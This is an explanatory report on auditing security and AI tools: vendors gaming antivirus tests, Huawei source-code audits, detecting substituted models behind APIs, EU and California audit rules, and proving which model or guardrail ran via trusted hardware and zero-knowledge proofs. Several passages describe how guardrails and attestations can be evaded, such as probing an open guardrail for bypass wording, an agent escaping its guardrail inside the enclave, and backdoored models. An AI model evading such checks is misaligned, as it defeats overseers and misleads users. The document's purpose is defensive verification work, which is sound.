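On April 30, 2015, three laboratories that test antivirus software accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them products that behaved differently from those its customers had. The three were AV-TEST of Germany, AV-Comparatives of Austria and Virus Bulletin of Britain, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

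Qihoo's product contained four detection engines, the parts that decide whether a file is malicious. The laboratories said in a joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, that every product Qihoo submitted had an engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Users in Qihoo's main market had the opposite settings. The laboratories said their data showed that the users' settings gave considerably less protection and probably more false alarms, according to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). They withdrew all the certifications they had given the company that year.

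Qihoo replied that all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories, because Western users behave differently online. It also denied sending the testers a different version and said it would stop taking part in their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Both claims could be true if the testers' copy differed only in its settings. But many people never change the default settings, so the certificates didn't apply to the protection they had.

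The laboratories couldn't have avoided the problem just by downloading the program themselves, because some of the copies with Bitdefender's engine switched on came from parts of Qihoo's websites that appeared to be public.

Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* reports that, besides Qihoo, testers caught another Chinese company, Tencent, trying to influence its test results.

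By October 2017 Qihoo had AV-TEST certificates again, this time two for version 9.2 of the same product. One was for "Avira+Bitdefender" and the other for "Default Engine", so a user could see which applied to her settings. AV-TEST states that a certificate covers the tested version at the time of testing. That limit is sensible but easy to overlook when a company puts the logo on its website.

### Huawei's source code and the equipment in use

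Britain tried a much deeper audit of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined the source code of products for British networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's UK company (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019), but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work and an independent board oversaw it (ITPro, *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*).

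Reading the source code was not enough, because networks run the compiled program. The NCSC wanted the centre to compile the code it held and show that the result matched the program installed in British networks, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. This requires a reproducible build, or something close to one, which the centre struggled to get.

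Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that without a match between the reviewed software and the shipped software, Huawei could have submitted a clean version for review and shipped one with a backdoor. Different parts of a network could also run different builds on the same hardware, so a match for one part wouldn't have verified the others.

The centre found poor coding practices and, in 2019, a flaw that the board considered nationally significant, though nobody exploited it before it was fixed. ITPro reports that officials did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress during 2020 on matching the source code to the shipped programs, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The reports embarrassed Huawei, which owned the centre, so an audit funded by the maker can still be critical. It probably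 helped that Huawei didn't control what the board published.

A laboratory that read Glaze's source code would face the same problem as the centre in Banbury. It should therefore build the installer from the code it had read and compare it with the download on the university's site. Unless the build is reproducible, the laboratory can't show that it audited the program artists use.

### Whether an online service runs the model it names

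An auditor of an online service usually has no file to compare. A company can advertise a large model and answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to hide this. The company can use a quantized copy of the advertised model, answer only some requests with the cheaper model, or recognise a tester's standard questions and use the advertised model for those.

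*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. A language model usually gives different answers to the same prompt, so the tester can't expect an exact match. Instead she does the following:

1. She sends a set of prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model that she trusts.
2. She measures how different the two sets of answers are.
3. She calculates how often a difference that large would arise if both sets came from the same model.

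If the third step gives a frequency below 5%, she concludes that the service is probably running something else. The researchers tried such tests on a million answers from five models, including quantized versions, and published the answers for others to use.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same approach on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from the official models on sets of maths and science questions. A second method, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers, gave broadly similar results. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the answers they compared.

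A failed test doesn't prove fraud either. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. It flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In simulations of services that took 10% of their answers from a cheaper or different model, the test caught at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 setups. Other tests that allowed for the same honest variation caught none of these cases with 200 requests.

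These are good results for a difficult problem, but a flag is still weak evidence. If 10 out of 100 services cheated in this way, a test with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 6 honest services. Only slightly more than half of the flags would be correct, so an auditor should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

Guardrails are harder to check than chatbots because a guardrail's answers contain so little information. If a cheaper model disagreed with Llama Guard on 2% of prompts, and a service used the cheaper model for 10% of requests, only about one answer in 500 would differ. A customer could at least download Llama Guard and run the same prompts through her own copy.

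Nobody outside Pangram can do that with its detector. An auditor could instead keep a private set of essays, record their scores during the audit, and resubmit the essays each month from an ordinary customer's account. If the scores changed, she would know the model or its settings had changed. If they stayed the same, that would be good evidence that customers still had the audited version, as long as the company couldn't recognise her essays or her account.

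### Why inspection did not save Kaspersky

In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. To try to win back trust, Kaspersky announced a Global Transparency Initiative the same year and later opened centres where governments and business customers could examine its source code.

The US government knew about the centres. A footnote in the *Final Determination* by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cites Kaspersky's page about them. The Bureau still banned the company in June 2024 from providing antivirus software or other security products in the United States or to US persons anywhere. According to the Bureau, Kaspersky then had more than 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients worldwide.

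The Bureau's reasons had little to do with the code that visitors could read. Better Regulation's *BIS issues first ICTS ban prohibiting sales and updates to Kaspersky products* explains that the Bureau objected to Kaspersky's ability to install malicious software on users' computers and to withhold updates that recognise new malware. The Bureau rejected the safeguards Kaspersky offered against malicious code because the company could still pass on what it knew about users' devices to people who wanted to attack them. It was also concerned that people might run Kaspersky's code without knowing, because other companies built it into their own products.

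Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on theoretical concerns and the political climate, not on an evaluation of its products. It had also offered to let a trusted third party verify the products.

Kaspersky had a point, because the published reasons were largely about what it could do. Almost any antivirus company could do the same, since its program has to read users' files and install updates quickly, and passing a test can't disprove that ability. But Kaspersky also had to answer to the Russian government, and no review of its code could show how it would respond to an order from Moscow. A visitor to a transparency centre couldn't examine future updates or see what happened to users' data after it reached a server.

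Inspection gave useful evidence about Kaspersky's current product but only weak evidence about how the company would act in the future. That uncertainty was a good reason for a government department to choose another supplier. A private user whose files interest no government might reasonably have cared more about how well the scanner caught ordinary malware, but the US ban took that choice away from users there.

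### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU. It treats some security products as "important" and divides these into two classes with different checks. Class I includes malware scanners, a category that covers what people usually call antivirus or antimalware software (European Union, 2025). The table shows where tools like those in earlier sections would probably fall.

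| Tool | Place under the Act | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner or VPN that users install | Important, class I | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Intrusion detection system | Important, class II | An outside body |
| Paid cloak or detector that runs on the user's computer | Ordinary product | The maker |
| Detector available only through a website | Probably outside the Act | Nobody under the Act |
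| Free tool with no commercial purpose | Probably outside the Act | Nobody under the Act |

Makers of open-source products in either class can also check their own work if they publish the technical documentation. The outside bodies must be independent of the maker, can't sell related consulting services to it, and can't tie their assessors' pay to the results.

Glaze is probably outside the Act, because the university gives it away and doesn't appear to make money from it. Urban VPN Proxy is free too, but the Act generally treats software as commercial if users have to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving the software. As a VPN, the extension would probably belong in class I. The Act also requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose, and a VPN has no obvious reason to copy people's conversations with ChatGPT. However, the maker could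 declare the extension compliant without an outside check if it fully applied recognised standards.

Most of these requirements don't apply until December 11, 2027, and even then they cover products already on the market only if the maker substantially modifies them. The main duty in force by December 2026 is to report security problems. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that this duty began on September 11, 2026, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the EU's reporting platform opened the same day.

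A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, or of a weakness that attackers are already using, and more details within 72 hours. This duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act. Planting malicious code in a product counts as a severe incident, so an attack like the one on Guardrails AI in May 2026 could now trigger a report, depending on whether the package counted as a commercial product.

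Member states were also supposed to try to have enough outside bodies in place by December 11, 2026. If there are too few, makers of class II products may have to wait for an assessment before they can sell them.

National authorities can inspect products jointly, in what are called sweeps, and can obtain them under a cover identity. This is a good way to counter the trick that Qihoo's testers described, as long as the inspectors get the product the way ordinary customers do and don't change its settings.

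The Act covers a product's security, so a CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules, doesn't show that a scanner catches most malware or that a detector is accurate. Member states can also restrict a supplier for non-technical reasons even if its product meets every requirement, so the marking doesn't settle a case like Kaspersky's.

### California's registry of auditors

The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), which became law on September 9, requires the state to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

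A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition sets no minimum developer size, so the registry isn't limited to audits of the largest AI companies. An audit of how a privacy filter handles personal data could qualify if a California law required controls on that handling, but a test of how well Glaze resists mimicry, or of how often Pangram flags human essays, normally wouldn't. An earlier version, summarised by the California Assembly, covered only audits that a state statute required.

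Registered auditors can't have financial or business ties to the company that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, though they can accept reasonable payment for the audit. They can't review systems they helped build, and they can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Someone who worked on the audited system for the company in the past 12 months can't take part in the audit. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

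The auditor must also describe what she didn't assess and where she lacked access or evidence. This is valuable, but she must give the report to the company she audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A user might therefore see only a registration number in an advertisement. The state's website will carry a warning that registration is not an endorsement.

### What a useful audit report would state

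Most users will never read a long technical report, but they could learn a lot from a one-page summary. For a downloadable tool, the summary should give the hash of the file the auditor examined, so that users can check whether they have the same one. It should also list the settings the auditor used, since two people with the same file can have different protection. For a hosted tool, the summary can give a version name and the test dates, but users still have to trust the company to run that version unless special hardware attests that it does.

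The auditor should say how she got the tool. A copy she bought under another name is better evidence about what customers receive than one the maker sent her. She should also list the access she had and anything she asked for but didn't get. If she read the source code, she should say whether she could match it to the released file.

An auditor should describe the tests precisely enough for users to compare them with their own situation. A teacher can learn very little from "99.9% accurate". If the auditor instead reports two false alarms on 3,000 essays by second-year university students, the teacher can infer that the true rate for similar essays is probably below about 0.2%, and that the result may not apply to her class of 12-year-olds.

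An auditor should report a tool's failures in as much detail as its passes. For a cloak, she should list the attacks that worked and the ones that didn't, and say how long she spent on them. Two months of failed attacks are much better evidence that a cloak works than two days of them. If a working attack would be dangerous to publish, she can describe how much protection it removed without explaining how to carry it out.

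An expiry date on an audit result would stop a maker from advertising the same pass for years. The result should expire when the maker releases a version with a different model, or earlier if circumstances change. A detector's result might reasonably last a few months, because students start using new chatbots. A cloak's result should expire when somebody publishes a better attack.

The summary should also state who paid for the audit, whether the maker could have stopped its publication, and how many other audits of the same version the maker commissioned. A school choosing a detector could then distinguish a maker that passed its only audit from a maker that passed just one of five.

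## Proving which tool ran without revealing its secrets

An auditor who has tested a company's detector can resubmit the same essays every month to check whether the company still uses it. But the company could switch models between her checks, and a student whose essay is flagged can't tell which model flagged it. The company could attach evidence to every answer showing which model produced it, while keeping the model's weights secret. This evidence can come from special hardware or from a mathematical proof about the calculation.

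### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor or cloud machine. The machine's operator can start a program there but can't alter it unnoticed. Phones use TEEs for fingerprint recognition, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program a TEE is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps for a public program *f* that turns a user's input *x* into an output *r*:

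1. The operator loads *f* into the TEE, and the hardware calculates a hash of it, *m*, called the measurement.
2. The program turns *x* into *r* and calculates a hash of the two together, *d*.
3. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a secret key that the operator can't reach.
4. The user checks the signature with a public key from the chip maker or cloud provider. She compares *m* with a hash she has calculated from the published program, and *d* with a hash of her own input and the answer she received.

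If the operator changes one line of the program, *m* will be different. If he alters the answer afterwards, *d* won't match, and if he edits the document, the signature check will fail.

The program has to be public so that the user has something to compare *m* with. She also needs a reproducible build, so that she or someone she trusts can turn the published source into a program with the same hash. But the program can load secret material, such as a detector's weights, after the hardware has measured the program. If it also hashes the weights and adds that hash to the signed document, a user can tell that two answers came from the same model without seeing the model.

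### Proving that a guardrail ran

People who chat with an AI agent usually have to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail checks the agent's replies. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets the developer prove it. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and starts first, so the hardware measures both the wrapper and the guardrail. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes all its inputs, tool calls and replies through the guardrail. The user gets proof that the guardrail ran, while the agent's instructions stay secret.

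The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can answer Telegram messages, inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves TEE. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 for unsafe content and a fact-checking program called Loki.

The system's developers tested it by changing the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times. The user's check caught every change. These tests mainly show that the developers built the system correctly, since hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes.

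The TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. With Llama Guard, producing and checking a reply took roughly 3.4 seconds instead of 2.5. Signing the document added a tenth of a second, and checking it took the user's computer 5 milliseconds.

The machine with the TEE cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mostly because the whole guardrail program and its operating system had to fit in the TEE's memory. But the baseline machine was very cheap, so the price rose from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, or from about $8 to $140 a month. That increase might matter to a hobbyist but would be negligible for a company that sells financial advice.

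### Why it is not proof of safety

In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 recognised 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54) and missed 46%. Suppose a company puts this guardrail on a chatbot for teenagers and attaches a proof to every reply. If 1,000 of the replies are unsafe and the guardrail does as well as it did in the test, it will let 460 of them through. All 460 will come with a valid proof, because the guardrail did run each time.

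The proof is still useful to the teenagers' parents because it gives them their only reason to think that published tests of Llama Guard apply to this chatbot. They can then look up the guardrail's error rates and decide that 54% is not good enough.

Those error rates come from ordinary conversations, and a dishonest developer can cause more errors on purpose. The guardrail has to be open for the proof to work, so the developer can run a copy and search for wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice and presents a valid proof each time. They warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

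The signed document also had gaps in what it covered. The wrapper sent each text to OpenRouter, an online service that offers many companies' models, instead of running Llama Guard inside the TEE. The document therefore proves that the program requested Llama Guard's verdict from OpenRouter, not that Llama Guard gave it. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The hardware also doesn't measure the private agent. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might get around the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not code.

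In the Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the agent says no. The signed document covers this reply but not the question, so a dishonest operator could reuse a genuine "no" as the answer to something else. The reply also contains the line "tee_verified: true", but the agent wrote that line itself, so a user can't verify anything without checking the signed document.

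### Tying an audit to the model in use

A parent who looks up Llama Guard's error rates has to find a test of the right version. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to send the test result with the model's answer.

The auditor sends her test program and test data to a trusted execution environment (TEE) in encrypted form, and the maker does the same with its model. Neither can see what the other has sent. The TEE runs the test and signs a document that links the score to the hashes of the model, test program and test data. The document goes into a public transparency log.

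When a customer later uses the model, a TEE fetches that document, loads the model and compares hashes. If the hashes don't match, it stops. Otherwise, the customer gets an answer with a signed statement linking that answer to her question, the model and the model's score.

With this system, a maker can't submit one model for testing and serve another. It would have caught the settings Qihoo's testers complained about only if the hashes covered settings as well as files. The test data can also stay secret, so the maker can't train its model on the answers. But customers then can't judge whether the test was good, so they have to trust the auditor, or a regulator who has seen the data.

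Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their TEE had no graphics chip and little memory, so they had to quantize the model. Producing 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Running the model on a similar processor without the TEE cost $2.61, so the lack of a graphics chip raised the cost about 22-fold, and the TEE then slightly more than doubled it.

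Newer graphics chips have their own TEEs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the TEE reduced tokens per second by 15.4% for one request at a time and by 2.9% for 64 at once. With slowdowns this small, performance is no longer a good reason for a detector company to refuse.

The prototype lets a maker have the TEE test a quantized copy of a large model and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from it. This is a loophole because the two can behave differently. In the researchers' tests, the quantized model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision one 58.9%, partly because the full one could read longer texts. A detector's false-alarm rate could also differ between the two versions, so a school should ask for the score of the one it will use.

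### What outsiders can check in Apple's system

Millions of people already own devices that can use remote attestation automatically. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It isn't sold as a defence tool, but it deals with the problem of having to send private data to a server you can't see, which artists also face with WebGlaze.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that researchers can inspect a phone's hardware and software but normally cannot inspect a cloud server's. Apple's solution is for devices to send data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple promised to publish every version of the software those servers run and to record each one in a transparency log. Devices would send no data to a server running an altered program that was missing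 from the log.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders with a suitable Mac can do the following:

- list the published versions and check that the log is consistent
- download the program files for each version
- start a version in a simulated server on their own computer, and change it to see how it works
- send requests to demonstration models

A researcher could use this to look for code that stores people's requests. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws, up to $1 million for the worst kind, according to AppleInsider's *apple offers private cloud compute up for a security probe*. That gives skilled people an incentive to read the software that most open-source tools don't offer.

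The user's phone checks the attestation, so she doesn't have to understand it. But Apple also wrote the software that checks it, so she relies on researchers to examine the phone as well as the server. Researchers can learn little from the demonstration models about how accurate Apple's real models are. The system is designed to protect people's data, and its published software is much better evidence of that protection than of the quality of the answers.

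WebGlaze could do something similar. The artist's browser would upload a picture only if the server attested that it was running a public program that deletes the picture afterwards. The secret part of Glaze could run in a sandbox inside that program.

### Who users still have to trust

Remote attestation moves the user's trust from the toolmaker to others, starting with whoever holds the signing key, usually a chip maker or a cloud provider. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure programs correctly and protect its keys. A false document signed by Amazon would pass a user's check.

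For most users this is still an improvement. Amazon has no obvious reason to help a small detector company deceive a school, and it would risk a large business by doing so. It helps users less if they fear the government of the chip maker's country. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' TEEs, so that customers can choose whose signature to believe. But the model would then be in all of those TEEs, and a flaw in any one could leak its weights.

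The hardware can also fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks disclosed in 2025 that let someone with physical access to a machine extract secrets from its TEE. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that AMD, one of the affected chip makers, has added protections against some of the weaknesses. The second paper reports extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD's server chips using software alone, so preventing physical access isn't always enough.

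Physical access matters most when the person the user distrusts owns the machine. A detector company that rents a TEE in Amazon's data centre can't easily get to the hardware. WebGlaze runs on a machine in a University of Chicago basement, and the artist wants to check a promise made by people who could open that machine's case. An attestation from a rented machine would give the artist better evidence, even if the university is just as honest as Amazon.

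Someone also has to read the published program. A signature shows that the program with hash *m* ran, but it would still be valid if that program had a line that copied every essay to another server. Jin and colleagues expect that most users won't assess a guardrail themselves and will rely on the judgment of researchers and other developers. If a user matches *m* to the hash on the maker's website but doesn't know whether anyone independent has read the program, they have learned only that the maker is running the program it claims to run.

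### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the chip maker and the cloud provider from this list. The model's maker first publishes a commitment to the model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer for the user's input. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a version in which the user needs only the fingerprint, her input, the answer and the proof to check this. If the maker has secretly substituted a cheaper model, it can't produce a valid proof.

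Checking the proof has to take much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a user check such a sum without adding it up.

Suppose the maker claims that the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* + *y* + 4*xy* gives a total of 22 when you add up its values for the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. (The values are 3, 4, 5 and 10, so the claim is true.) The user checks it like this:

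1. She asks the maker to add up the two cases for *y* and leave *x* open. It sends 7 + 8*x*. She checks that *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 give 22 together: 7 + 15 = 22.
2. She picks a random value for *x*, say 5, which gives 47. The maker now has to show that *g*(5, *y*) adds up to 47. It sends 13 + 21*y*, and she checks that 13 + 34 = 47.
3. She picks a random value for *y*, say 2, which gives 55. She checks that *g*(5, 2) really is 55.

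If the maker had falsely claimed a total of 23, it would have had to send a wrong formula in step 1, such as 7 + 9*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the wrong formula almost certainly gives a wrong value. At *x* = 5, it gives 52 instead of 47. The maker would then have to defend another false claim in step 2, and the last check would very probably fail.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice, the maker takes the "random" numbers from a hash of its own messages. The maker can't predict this hash before writing the messages. It can then write the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. The last step uses the commitment, so the maker can't choose convenient weights at the end. Extra random numbers hide the real values from the user.

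Some steps in a language model aren't sums of products. For these, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the maker puts all valid input-output pairs in a table and proves that every pair it used is in that table.

A proof of this kind covers only the calculation. The company still receives the user's text, and the proof is equally valid if the server keeps a copy. A student who worries about where her essay goes would be better off with a TEE running a public program. The proof is also valid if the committed model has a backdoor, since that is the model that ran. Wang explicitly excludes poisoned training data from the threats his system protects against.

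### How long proofs take

Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens would take about a month.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

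The same month, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds for a model with 32 billion weights. The table compares these systems with two earlier ones.

| System | Weights in the model | Time per 1,000 tokens | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million | about 345 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | about 390 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
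| Sable | 32 billion | about 23 seconds | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 9 seconds | Help Net Security |

The times come from different hardware, and the systems don't all prove the same thing. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and at 110 tokens a second a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

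Proofs still take much more computation than the answers themselves. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software took to process the same text. But the original calculation is so cheap that a proof can cost little. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or roughly a 3,000-word essay. Proofs for 1,000 such essays would cost a university about $64, or less if it requested them only for the essays that the detector flagged.

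Small tools need much less. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that a proof for a language model with 250,000 weights took 14 seconds to produce on a laptop and half a second to check. A model of that size can't write a useful essay, but a simple spam or malware filter might not need to be much larger.

Makers can reduce the extra computation further if users accept weaker evidence. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the maker commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The user then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks only the numbers along it. The maker's extra work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments, this check exposed models that behaved very differently from the promised one, but Anchuri and colleagues don't claim that it catches every possible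 cheat. It also reveals some of the model's weights.

### The model that the proof covers

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations done in whole numbers, but companies normally run their models with rounded decimals. The maker has to convert its model, and the converted version sometimes gives different answers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. Converted versions of two related models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a standard knowledge test, so the differences often don't matter much.

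They do matter if a company runs the ordinary model and tries to prove its answers with the converted one. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differed from the original on at least 6.8% of tokens. At that rate, a 100-token reply has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching completely. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which none of 192 ordinary replies matched, so an honest company would have failed the check every time.

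The company can solve this by serving the converted model to everyone. A school would then need error rates for the converted detector, because the old rates describe a slightly different tool.

Current proof systems suit guardrails better than chatbots. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a text, and a guardrail's verdict is a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". But the text can't be longer than 1,024 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also notes that FlashProve works only with models that, like Maverick, use a fraction of their weights for each token. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

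Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion. His system records what the ordinary model did and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation were right, apart from normal rounding. If a company cheated on half the pieces, 20 random checks would all miss it about once in a million times. A company could keep retrying until the checks missed its cheating, so his system uses 315 checks by default for proofs that anyone can verify later.

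But with his default settings, a company could change just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check would catch a company that routes whole conversations to a cheaper model, but it could miss a change to a guardrail's verdict, which can depend on one word. A proof for a small model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds, so for now the method is slower than the ones it is meant to replace.

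Users of any of these systems have to trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify that FlashProve's protocol does what it should. They also wrote a slow checker in Lean, and it agreed with the fast one in every test. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, according to Help Net Security. Somebody competent has to read them, as with a TEE's published program.

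### Proving a test score

A detector company could also prove its error rates. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed this because customers otherwise have to trust the company's own test results. The company commits to its model's weights, runs the model on a set of test texts, and proves that the committed model got the claimed score. A customer who later receives an answer with a proof can check that the same model produced it.

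Slow proofs are less of a problem here because the maker needs to prove a score only once for each version. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proof times for a 512-token text ranging from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, proving a test on 3,000 short essays would take about four and a half days on one graphics chip.

If the maker sees the test before it commits to a model, it can train a model that has memorised the answers and prove, truthfully, that this model gets them right. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) praises an earlier protocol that prevents this. The customer reveals her test texts only after the maker has committed to its model and she has committed to the texts. The maker then loses a deposit if it can't prove the score it promised. The texts have to be new each time, because the maker can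 train its next version on any she has already revealed.

The customer also has to choose the right texts. If the FTC is right about Workado's training data, the company might have been able to prove a high score on academic writing, but that would not have helped customers with marketing copy.
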